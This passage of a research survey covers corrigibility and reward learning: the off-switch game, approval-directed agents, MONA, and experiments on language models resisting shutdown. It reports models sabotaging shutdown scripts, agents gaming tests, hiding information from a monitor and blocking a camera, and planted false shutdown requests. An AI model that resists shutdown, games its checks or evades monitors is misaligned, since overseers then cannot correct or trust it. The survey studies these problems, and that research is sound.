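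Some results were encouraging. Larger reward models withstood more optimisation, and the effect was regular enough to predict. A language model with 6 billion parameters exploited the reward model about as much as one with 1.2 billion, although Casper and colleagues cite a study in which more capable agents were more likely to hack their rewards. A penalty for drifting from the original model had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. The gold model's labels contained no human mistakes, so the experiment measured only the errors that come from learning, which would add to any mistakes in human feedback.

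Methods that do without a separate reward model have the same weakness. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as direct preference optimisation, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) reports that even meaningless text can fool more recent reward models.

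In most of these experiments, the reward model stays fixed while something optimises against it, as in the Atari runs for which Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning. New feedback during training corrects the reward model's errors only after the agent has begun to exploit them. That delay is acceptable when the result is a badly written summary, but not when it is an action that people cannot undo.

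A correct reward model would not guarantee a safe agent either, because the policy also has to generalise. An agent that earned its reward in training while leaving vases intact may have learned to avoid vases, or only to follow the routes it used in training. Its behaviour could look the same in both cases until someone moved the furniture. Leike and colleagues called this kind of mismatch the reward-result gap and treated it as a separate challenge.

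### Is the feedback safe from influence?

A more accurate reward model does not help when an agent can change what people see or think. Suppose a coding agent deletes the record of a failed test before a reviewer looks at its work. The reviewer would approve the work, so a reward model that perfectly predicted the reviewer's judgment would give it a high score.

Leike and colleagues made an exception for reward tampering in their own argument. They thought better reward models could in principle solve reward gaming, in which an agent exploits mistakes in the reward function. For tampering, they wrote that designers might instead have to protect the software, the hardware and the feedback. They also suggested agents that judge their plans by the present reward model, an approach Everitt and colleagues analysed in detail. Both are fixes separate from improving the reward model, as is decoupled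 approval, which DeepMind tested two years after the paper by Leike and colleagues.

The risk depends partly on who gives the feedback. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has already happened in commercial products. But they attribute those cases to training on feedback from users rather than paid evaluators. A user may come back every day, whereas a paid evaluator usually compares two answers and moves on, so a system has more opportunity to influence what the user likes. Casper and colleagues give the example of a question-answering model that could earn better ratings by steering people away from difficult subjects.

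A model trained with an AI judge still has an incentive to exploit the judge's mistakes. One remedy is to show the judge an opponent's objections. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that such training makes reward hacking less common when the feedback comes from AI.

### Is feedback cheap enough for rare, severe failures?

Christiano's remark about earlier research depended on how much data RLHF needs. For common behaviour, that amount has turned out to be affordable. Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size they tested did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, but improved steadily with more. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but going over the same ones four times did not. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the effect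 of data size, so developers can't use their results to work out how many comparisons a given level of reliability would take.

Askell and colleagues reduced the number of new human comparisons needed by first training the reward model on public data that reflects people's preferences, such as votes on Stack Exchange and Reddit and vandalism that Wikipedia editors had reversed. This clearly improved the accuracy of large models when they were then trained on only 500 or 5,000 further comparisons.

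Human feedback may include few or no examples of rare failures. If a model does something disastrous once in 10,000 outputs, 50,000 random comparisons of two outputs each contain about 10 examples. If it does so once in a million outputs, there is a 90% chance that the comparisons contain none. Rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, evaluators would need to examine about 3 million outputs similar to those in real use and find no failures.

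Developers can do better by deliberately looking for failures. Leike and colleagues suggested training agents to find weaknesses in the reward model, and asking people about hypothetical situations before they occur. They also proposed using learned rules to block certain actions outright. For example, a personal assistant should never send some kinds of email, but a large negative reward might not prevent this if the predicted later reward outweighed it. As in constrained reinforcement learning, though, somebody has to know what to block, so some problem-specific work remains.

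Christiano regarded this problem as unsolved. The research he still wanted to see included work on failures that are rare compared with the amount of training data, and on cases where developers cannot train on examples from real use.

### Learned values with specific tests and limits

A system could learn what people value from broad feedback, while research on particular failures provides tests of what it has learned and limits on what it may do. Leike and colleagues allowed for both in 2018, proposing to test agents in specially designed environments, such as the gridworlds some of them had built. They also wanted to build safety properties explicitly into the agent when researchers could define them formally, citing safe interruptibility and relative reachability as examples. Casper and colleagues recommended several layers of protection that fail in different ways, but warned that such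 layers may be hard to find because many methods share RLHF's problems.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, showed how learned values could improve on an impact penalty. They observed that people have usually arranged a place to suit themselves before a robot arrives. If a vase stands intact in a busy room, the people who use the room have probably been avoiding it, so the robot should too.

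Suppose someone who doesn't care about the vase would knock it over on one trip in ten. The probability that it would still be intact after 20 trips is $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$. If the person does care, the probability is close to 1. A robot that began with even odds and finds the vase intact after 20 trips should be about 89% sure that the person cares.

The algorithm applies the same reasoning to every feature of a small world. It assumes that a person, Alice, has been acting there for some time and usually chooses actions that suit her. For each possible set of preferences $\theta$, it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led to the present state $s_0$:

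$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{histories ending in } s_0} p(\text{history} \mid \theta)$$

It picks the $\theta$ that makes the present state most likely and adds the resulting reward function to the one the designer wrote. Shah and colleagues compared this with a penalty on changes from the starting state and with relative reachability, in worlds where the designer's reward usually left something out:

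| World | Penalty on changes | Relative reachability | Preferences learned from the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's route | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train that the robot could break | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to pick, with no instruction to pick them | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Toy train that needs a battery, with no instruction to supply one | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
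| Vase that Alice never had a reason to pass | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the battery world, both penalties count using up a battery as a side effect. The learning robot starts with a running train and one battery missing, so it infers that Alice wants the train to run.

The last row shows why a limit may still be useful. Alice's route never went near that vase, so it would be intact whether or not she cared about it. The robot therefore learned nothing from the intact vase and broke it. The two penalties protected the vase because they don't depend on evidence about Alice. The robot did avoid the vase when it was uncertain where Alice had started, since some of her possible routes then went past it.

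A robot with both a penalty and learned preferences might succeed in all five worlds, but the designer would have to decide which takes priority. A penalty strong enough to protect the unfamiliar vase could stop the robot from using the battery. Learned preferences can also make a robot do too much. The robot in the apple world picked apples nobody had asked for, and Shah and colleagues weren't sure people would want this.

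The method also needed a complete model of how each world works and a handwritten list of features. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced both with trained networks and reproduced a simulated robot's skill from a single state. Shah saw the original algorithm as a demonstration that the state of the world contains information about what people want, which might become one part of an AI system that follows human norms. He did not expect the algorithm to replace impact measures directly.

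## Can uncertainty about human wishes, or seeking approval, make an agent accept shutdown?

Most earlier designs for safe shutdown kept the off-switch from affecting the agent's decisions. An agent that learns what people want might instead have its own reason to let them use the switch. If it is unsure what they want, it can treat being switched off as evidence that it was making a mistake. Or it can choose whatever its overseer would approve of, which normally includes stopping when told to. Uncertainty no longer gives the agent a reason to accept shutdown once it has nothing left to learn from people, and may never do so if its model of them is wrong. Seeking approval is less vulnerable to such errors but gives the agent an incentive to flatter or mislead its overseer.

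### A reward that only the person knows

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from their behavior. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) pointed out two flaws in using this method to align a robot. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning and copies their reward function will want coffee for itself. Second, the method assumes that people act as if nobody were watching, whereas a good teacher would explain the steps and show the robot where the spare coffee is.

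The four researchers, all at Berkeley, replaced it with a two-player game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter $\theta$ that describes what the human cares about. The human knows $\theta$. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value and updates these probabilities as it observes the human. Its objective is always to maximise the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be.

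In one of their examples, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta = 0.52$, and the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. A human working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. From that choice, the robot would learn only that $\theta$ is above 0.5, so it would guess 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot can infer that the human values them almost equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. This reduces the value of the human's items by 0.04 but increases the value of the robot's by 3.2.

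### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied the same idea to shutdown. A robot is considering an action worth $U$ to a person, but doesn't know $U$. It can act immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or defer by proposing the action and letting the person allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose a robot is considering an action worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 20 = -2$ on average. If the robot instead defers to a person who never makes mistakes, that person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the average is $0.6 \times 10 = 6$. The robot therefore leaves its off-switch alone, even though it gets no reward for obedience.

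In general, if the person allows an action of value $U$ with probability $\pi(U)$, the advantage of deferring over the robot's next best choice is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\bigl(\mathbb{E}[U],\ 0\bigr)$$

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person is perfectly rational, $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The result depends on the person's choice carrying information about $U$. If shutdowns came at random, deferring would never beat the better of the other two options. Utility indifference treats a press of the switch roughly as a random event, so at best it makes the agent indifferent to the switch.

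But people make mistakes. If the action is good with probability 0.9 and bad with probability 0.1, and the person makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, acting at once yields 7 on average. Deferring yields $9(1-e) - 2e = 9 - 11e$, so the robot defers only if $e$ is below 2/11, or about 0.18. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of confidence.

| Probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring | The robot defers if the error rate is |
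|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | $6 - 14e$ | Below 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | $9 - 11e$ | Below 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | $9.9 - 10.1e$ | Below 2% |
| 1 | 10 | $10 - 10e$ | Zero |

The result in the last row holds generally. A robot that is certain what people want has no reason to defer to anyone who might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought a robot was sometimes right not to defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

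They also considered people who err mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about $U$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi'(U)$ measures how sharply the person's willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot expects to gain because the person's decision depends on the action's value, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if that decision were random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and showed that five statistics determine the robot's choice.

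Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that is more uncertain about its user's wishes than the evidence warrants defers more but does less for its user. This loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

### Obedience and mistaken models

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied orders in general, not only shutdown. They compared a robot that always obeys with one that infers a person's preferences from all their orders and then does what it thinks best. They proved that, with a correct model of the person, the ideal version of the second robot never does worse on average than the obedient one, and does better if the person makes mistakes. As it learns the person's preferences, it obeys less often, until it follows an order only when that order is the best choice.

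A wrong model can reverse this result. In simulations, a robot whose model left out features people cared about obeyed too rarely and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did well. Milli and colleagues therefore advised designers to err on the side of obedience.

"Should Robots be Obedient?" also proposed a way for a robot to detect whether its model of human preferences is missing features. If the model includes everything that matters, one simple learning rule almost always agrees with a person's first order. The robot could obey unconditionally for a trial period and check how often the rule would have agreed with a first order. If the rule often disagrees, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying.

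Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* describes a case in which this test fails. A robot cannot tell two actions apart and records both as the same action. It predicts a person's orders perfectly during the trial period, then always carries out the worse action. If the better action is shutting down, the robot will ignore every later shutdown order.

His main example involves an error in the reward function. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and the person knows which. In 10% of cases a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than the safe action, so the faulty robot takes the risky one whatever the person says and whatever it learns about their preferences. In 5% of all cases this loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. The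 other cases can't make up for that, because no outcome is worth more than 2.

An off-switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot also rates shutting down as worse than going ahead. If separate code forces the robot to shut down on command, the person can order the safe action and switch the robot off if it disobeys, which gives an average result of 0.9. But this also fails if the robot can find a route that avoids the button.

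Carey argued that people need an off-switch mainly when something else has gone wrong. But in the off-switch game, the switch works only if the robot's starting beliefs, reward function and model of people are all close enough to correct. He wanted shutdown to depend on one small module that engineers could verify, and thought it feasible to describe such a system within the cooperative framework.

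### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about $U$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed from them and then decide for itself. Yudkowsky makes a version of this objection in *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the reference site Arbital, and concludes that uncertainty does not solve the shutdown problem for a sufficiently capable agent.

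Suppose an AI system thinks one of three goals is the right one and starts pursuing the first. Its programmers move towards the off-switch, so it rules that goal out and considers the other two equally likely. To put illustrative numbers on its options:

| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Split its efforts between the two remaining goals | 50 |
| Shut down and let people pursue the right goal less efficiently | 60 |
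| Avoid shutdown, study people until it knows the right goal, then pursue it | 100, minus the cost of learning |

The system would shut down willingly without the last option, but having that option gives it a reason to resist even while it is still uncertain, because it can foresee learning more later.

Designers would struggle to stop the system from learning which goal is right while keeping it willing to defer. It would defer only if it believed that people's behaviour reflected the right goal, and it could then learn the goal by watching them.

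A system's resistance to correction may not matter if its way of learning leads it to the right goal. But if it learns a wrong goal, it will resist correction just as it would if its designers had given it that goal from the start.

In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander published an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who had helped to develop the off-switch game, in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell made several replies:

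- A system should never become certain of a badly wrong goal unless its designers gave the right one a probability of zero at the start.
- If its starting beliefs excluded the exact truth but included a goal that gave people 99.9% of the benefit, they would probably still be much better off than without its help.
- "Keep observing" is itself an action in the off-switch game. If it could do any harm, for example by blocking a railway line, the system should ask permission.

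Yudkowsky answered that a system stops asking when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He also expected any learning rule people then knew how to write down to end up far from human values. Alexander thought the central disagreement was whether the system could end up wrong in a way that further evidence would not correct.

Carey's example shows that it could, since evidence about the person's preferences can't repair a sign error in the reward function. This seriously weakens reward uncertainty as a safeguard, because designers want an off-switch for when they aren't sure they have avoided such errors. But the example doesn't show that most errors would be disastrous, and Russell's second reply is reasonable for small ones. Uncertainty may also be useful in weaker systems that still have a lot to learn from people and few ways to resist them.

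### When the robot knows something the person does not

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, with Russell among the authors, dropped this assumption. In their main example, an AI assistant has code for deleting some files. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, but only the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and these are the results of running the code:

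| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code averages −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it averages +2. The overall average is then 1. It rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs version 1.0 code without asking and asks only about version 2.0 code. So the best policy sometimes bypasses the off-switch, even though the person is rational and both players want the same thing.

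If the assistant could say which code it had, the person could make every decision and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues proved that a player who knows everything the other knows can safely make the decision. Partial remedies are less reliable because giving the person more information, or allowing only short messages, can make the assistant defer less often.

Bypassing the switch in these games benefits the person. But someone without the assistant's information may not be able to tell a helpful assistant that bypasses the switch from a faulty one.

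### Approval-directed agents

Christiano's approval-directed agent, proposed in 2014, does not need to be uncertain about human values to accept shutdown. It estimates how highly its overseer, after thinking at length, would rate each action, and takes the one with the highest expected rating rather than the one with the best predicted outcome. When the overseer presses the off-switch, the agent stops because it expects the overseer to rate stopping above carrying on.

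Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* discusses how an agent trying to discover someone's goals might take that person's brain apart to gain information. An approval-directed agent only has to predict whether the person would approve of this, which isn't hard.

The overseer's ratings have to reflect how much is at stake. Suppose the agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so the agent drives across. If the overseer instead rates the detour 0.995 when the bridge is sound and 1 when it isn't, the detour's expected rating is slightly above 0.995, and the agent takes it.

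Christiano argued that the approach's failures would be mild. If the overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent will behave carelessly too, but it won't fight the overseer to protect a mistaken goal. But the agent can't use plans whose merits the overseer doesn't recognise. For example, a chess-playing agent would avoid a brilliant move that looked like a blunder to the overseer.

The two approaches can be combined, since an agent can use what it has inferred about a person's goals to predict that person's ratings. Christiano described them as complements in *Learn policies or goals?* on Arbital.

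### Does a corrigible agent become more corrigible?

In a 2017 essay called *Corrigibility*, the same title as the 2015 paper on shutdown, Christiano made the stronger claim that a sufficiently corrigible agent will tend to become more corrigible over time. Even if the agent understands its overseer's preferences imperfectly, it can know that the overseer wants it to understand them better. He argued that it will therefore help to correct its own errors, and that if it designs a successor, it will try to make one that shares the overseer's actual preferences rather than its own mistaken version of them. Christiano compared this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where small missteps don't matter, rather than along a balance beam.

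He contrasted this with an agent that accepts correction only because correction serves its long-term goals. If those goals differ slightly from the overseer's, the agent and overseer become adversaries. He thought this could also happen in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, because the robot's model of people is inevitably somewhat wrong.

Yudkowsky objected to relying on corrigibility that an AI system had learned from examples, without a principle simple enough for people to formalise and check. He argued that a system might seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, then behave in unforeseen ways when it reconsiders the same principle once it is more intelligent. Christiano replied that he expected corrigibility to shape how the system reasoned, rather than to be a rule it would stop and reconsider.

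But he conceded that learned corrigibility can itself fail in situations unlike those used in training, so it can't be relied on to prevent such failures. He also argued informally and didn't specify how corrigible an agent has to be at the start. Overseers may find it hard to judge how corrigible an agent is, because they can see what it does more easily than why.

### MONA

Approval-directed agents still have a reason to influence the ratings. An agent that searches through whole plans for the one with the highest rating could find a plan whose description misleads the overseer. One remedy is to have the agent consider one action at a time, as in the decoupled-approval experiments.

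Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested how much of the problem a one-step approach removes. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. At step $i$, a MONA agent ignores future rewards and chooses the action $a_i$ that maximises

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action led to.

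A coding agent might write tests and then a program that has to pass them. Say correct tests earn 1, whether thorough or trivial, and the program earns the fraction of tests it passes, which is 60% of the thorough ones or all the trivial ones. An ordinary agent expects 1.6 from thorough tests and 2 from trivial ones, so it learns to write trivial ones. Under MONA, the program's score doesn't affect how the agent learns to write tests. If the overseer adds 0.5 for thoroughness, thorough tests earn 1.5 and trivial tests earn 1. If the overseer couldn't tell them apart, both would earn the same, so the agent would have no reason to prefer the trivial ones.

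The researchers ran a version of this task and two others:

| Task | What ordinary reinforcement learning taught the agent |
|---|---|
| Write tests, then a program | Write correct but trivial tests |
| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on it | Hide the nationality in the text in a form that a monitor misses |
| Push blocks in a gridworld watched by a camera | Block the camera, then score twice |

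MONA prevented the unwanted strategy in each task. In the programming task, over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents scored well on their own tests but badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA agents had lower training scores but did much better on the held-back tests. MONA also worked with fairly noisy approval ratings, but multi-step reward hacking could return if the ratings depended on observed outcomes.

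Farquhar and colleagues used a causal influence diagram to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. This result is relevant to shutdown because an agent that considers only the present step has no reason to stay switched on to earn future rewards. However, none of the three tasks in their experiments included an off-switch.

The same analysis shows that the agent still has an incentive to influence the rating of its current action. MONA therefore doesn't prevent an assistant from telling users what they want to hear, or from persuading an overseer that a bad action will turn out well. Decoupled approval was designed to address tampering with the rating, which is a different part of the problem. MONA also removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning creates, so a model could still pursue long schemes for reasons it acquired elsewhere in training.

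The evidence for MONA comes from a gridworld and from two-step tasks with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model. MONA also reduces performance, because an agent limited to plans the overseer understands will miss good plans that nobody has thought of. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a winning move that expert commentators first took for a blunder, and MONA would discourage such discoveries. Because of this loss in performance, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for training the systems of 2025, whose potential for harm they considered limited.

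### Making shutdown a property of its own

Other researchers have tried to make an agent accept shutdown regardless of what it believes about human values. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley considered an agent that can press a shutdown button, prevent others from pressing it, or leave it alone. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* explains, he showed that under certain assumptions about rational choice, the agent will prevent shutdown if it expects to do more good by running, and cause shutdown if it expects to do less. One assumption is that the agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.

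Thornley's solution is to drop the requirement that an agent rank every pair of outcomes. His agent has preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. If it will shut down after an hour either way, it prefers making ten paperclips to making five. But it has no preference between making five in one hour and making ten in two.

Having no preference is different from being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between tea and coffee should choose the tea if it comes with a free biscuit, but someone who can't rank two careers may still be unable to rank them when one offers a slightly higher salary. A gap in the agent's preferences therefore doesn't depend on adding an exact amount of utility for shutdown, as utility indifference does. In 2025 Thornley argued that an agent with such gaps, if it also meets some other conditions, will pursue its goals while ignoring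 how likely it is to be shut down at any given time.

He and four colleagues have trained simple agents this way in gridworlds. Their reward function gives less reward for a given running time the more often the agent has recently chosen it, so the agents learned to choose between running times at random while still doing well within each. This doesn't show that the method would give a large language model the same preferences, or that the preferences would persist in unfamiliar situations.

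In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli and colleagues proposed that an agent has to compare its options on obedience first and consider the task only to break ties. An agent that merely loses 1,000 points for ignoring a shutdown command will still ignore it for a task worth 1,001, and no finite penalty prevents this for every possible task. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that putting obedience first is safe only if the equipment around the agent can operate safely when the agent stops.

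In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), Vincent Conitzer proposes making shutdown an AI system's main goal. Developers would keep the system inside two nested sandboxes, with a shutdown button between them. If the system became able to escape the inner sandbox, it would press the button before it could escape the outer one. This deliberately breaks the 2015 condition that an agent should have no incentive to cause its own shutdown. The proposal also assumes that the system's abilities don't jump suddenly, that developers have anticipated every dangerous ability, that the system has the intended goal, and that people stop building stronger systems after it shuts down.

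These proposals would handle Carey's faulty robot better than reward uncertainty does, because they don't require the agent to understand human values correctly. But developers would still have to succeed in training the agent to have the proposed property. An agent with Thornley's preferences may also have no reason to repair a broken off-switch, whereas an approval-directed agent would repair it if its overseer wanted that.

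### Which approach do deployed systems resemble?

Language models trained with RLHF are closer to approval-directed agents than to the robot in the off-switch game, because they learn to produce answers that people would rate highly. Standard RLHF doesn't give the model explicit probabilities for what its users might want. Alexander noted that there was no natural place for them in gradient descent, the process that adjusts a neural network towards whatever earns reward. Russell replied that this was a limitation of deep learning, and that future systems might combine deep learning with methods that are easier to program.

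The resemblance is weaker for language-model agents. When developers reward an agent because its finished program passes a set of tests, they reward all the steps that led to that outcome, including steps that no overseer would have approved. MONA was meant to avoid this kind of training.

Developers also train models directly to accept shutdown. Under Anthropic's 2026 constitution, for example, Claude should not undermine people's ability to correct it or shut it down. *The Veto Variable* (2026) relates this training to Christiano's argument. It suggests that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown could plausibly make corrigibility stable, but only if what the model learns carries over to situations unlike those in training.

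## Do language models resist being shut down?

Language models came into wide use without utility indifference, safe interruptibility or any other mechanism built to make an agent accept shutdown. Their developers relied mainly on training them to follow instructions. Researchers can therefore test directly whether the newer methods solved this older problem by telling a model that it is about to be stopped.

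In 2025, several models disabled a shutdown script to finish a set of maths problems, and some did so even after being explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Newer models nearly always stop when they can check who sent the request, but none of the seven in the largest test did so every time. The main cause seems to be a tendency to finish tasks, probably learned in training and made worse by unclear instructions. There is much less evidence that the models were trying to survive.

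### Palisade's maths test

The best-known experiment comes from Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI agents. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave each model a few simple maths problems to solve on a computer it could control by typing commands, including one to fetch each problem. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down. If the model did nothing, it could not finish the task, but it had enough access to alter or disable the shutdown script.

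When Palisade tested OpenAI's o3 without telling it to allow a shutdown, the model sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. Palisade then added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". According to The Blaze's *OpenAI sabotaged commands to prevent itself from being shut off*, o3 still resisted in 7 of 100 runs, while OpenAI's codex-mini resisted in 12 and its o4-mini in 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied with the instruction. Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never resisted, with or without it.

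Critics pointed out that the models had conflicting orders, since they couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. Schlatter and his colleagues responded by writing four clearer prompts, which all told the model to allow the shutdown even if it had not completed the task. The strictest added that this took priority over "literally any other instruction". Clearer wording reduced resistance but often did not end it. Codex-mini prevented shutdown in 47% of tests when told to allow it even if the task was unfinished. That rate was higher than its earlier one, partly because Palisade had also moved the order from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions. The move increased resistance even though OpenAI trains its models to put developers' instructions above users'.

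Palisade's later paper, *Shutdown resistance in large language models*, covered 13 models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that the three most capable (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted in 88–95% of runs without an order to allow shutdown. Putting the order in the user's message cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5. Grok 4 was much less responsive, and the placement of the order mattered a great deal. The last figure in this table comes from News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies*.

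| Instruction to Grok 4 | Runs in which it resisted |
|---|---|
| No order to allow shutdown | 93% |
| Order in the user's message | 72% |
| The same, stating that shutdown comes before the task | 67% |
| The same, stating that shutdown comes before any other instruction | 2% |
| Order in the system prompt | 97% |

Palisade also varied the prompt to look for a survival motive. Every model tested resisted more when told that the computer held its only copy and that it would "never run again". Asking models to let "the machine" shut down, instead of "yourself", reduced resistance only in o3. Schlatter and his colleagues warned that the "never run again" prompt was especially unrealistic and that the models had probably recognised it as fiction.

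When Palisade Research asked the models to explain their behavior, many wrote that they had needed to finish the task. One answer quoted in *Shutdown resistance* was that the model broke the instruction because "without doing so the task could not be completed". But these explanations are weak evidence about motives. One model wrote that it had followed an order to override the shutdown, when the order had been to allow it.

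### Were the instructions ambiguous?

Members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* describes their version of the test, which they ran mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted the model as compliant only if its next step was to ask for another problem, which triggered the shutdown. Looking at a file or trying to save its answers counted as a failure, so the failure rates include much more than sabotage. Each result in the table covers 1,000 runs.

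| What the researchers told Gemini | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown before the warning | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before all other instructions, and it should keep asking for problems | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace it and it will be wiped | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the shutdown comes after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

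o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run under the last three conditions, with 500 runs each.

Gemini's written reasoning supported the team's interpretation. Whenever Gemini disobeyed the advance warning, its reasoning included having to complete the task or save its progress. In 33% of the failures without advance warning, and 89% of the smaller number with it, the reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle. One researcher compared this to an escape room in which a voice announces that picking up the key will end the game early. A player might well assume the announcement was part of the game.

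These results make a strong survival drive unlikely in the three models, because the threat of replacement had no effect once the priorities were clear. They don't show that ambiguity fully explains the behavior. The successful prompt both ranked the instructions and explained how to comply, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The team didn't test Grok 4, and when the team tried Palisade's clearer prompts in its own environment, they worked less well than the team's prompts.

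A small replication reached the same result for one model. BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown resistance revisited* reports that o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's prompt and in none of 100 with a version of DeepMind's prompt. The second result is still consistent with a true resistance rate of up to about 3%.

Palisade replied that the two groups largely agreed. Its researchers had raised survival as one hypothesis, but they also thought the models resisted mainly to finish the task. The groups disagreed about how much clear wording had fixed, since telling models to put shutdown above everything else had not eliminated resistance in all of them. Ambiguity also could not easily explain why an order was less effective in the system prompt. Palisade had tried harder maths problems too, in case easy ones made the test look like a trick, and found almost no difference. According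 to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, Palisade concluded that neither survival behaviour nor ambiguity could be "the whole explanation".

Palisade also argued that researchers who search long enough can find a prompt that removes almost any bad behaviour. This limits what DeepMind's perfect scores can show, but Palisade's own work has a similar limit. Palisade acknowledges in *Help keep AI under human control* that experiments of this kind mostly prove that a behaviour can occur, and reveal less about when or why it does.

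### Stopping newer models in the middle of coding work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026) tested seven newer models using recordings of coding agents at work, rather than a task invented around shutdown. The researchers cut the recordings off at various points and inserted a request to stop. Some recordings came from the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and others from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions. The six requests ranged from "Stop now, please" to an announcement of a production emergency. A model could stop, postpone, refuse or check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from its trusted operator.

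Over 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The researchers also ran the benchmark tests without the signature check, and planted false shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read while working. The last column of this table covers those false requests, so stopping counts as an error there.

| Model | Failed to stop, Terminal-Bench | The same, no signature check | Failed to stop, SWE-chat | Stopped for a planted request |
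|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 6.1% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 1.7% | 5 of 32 |
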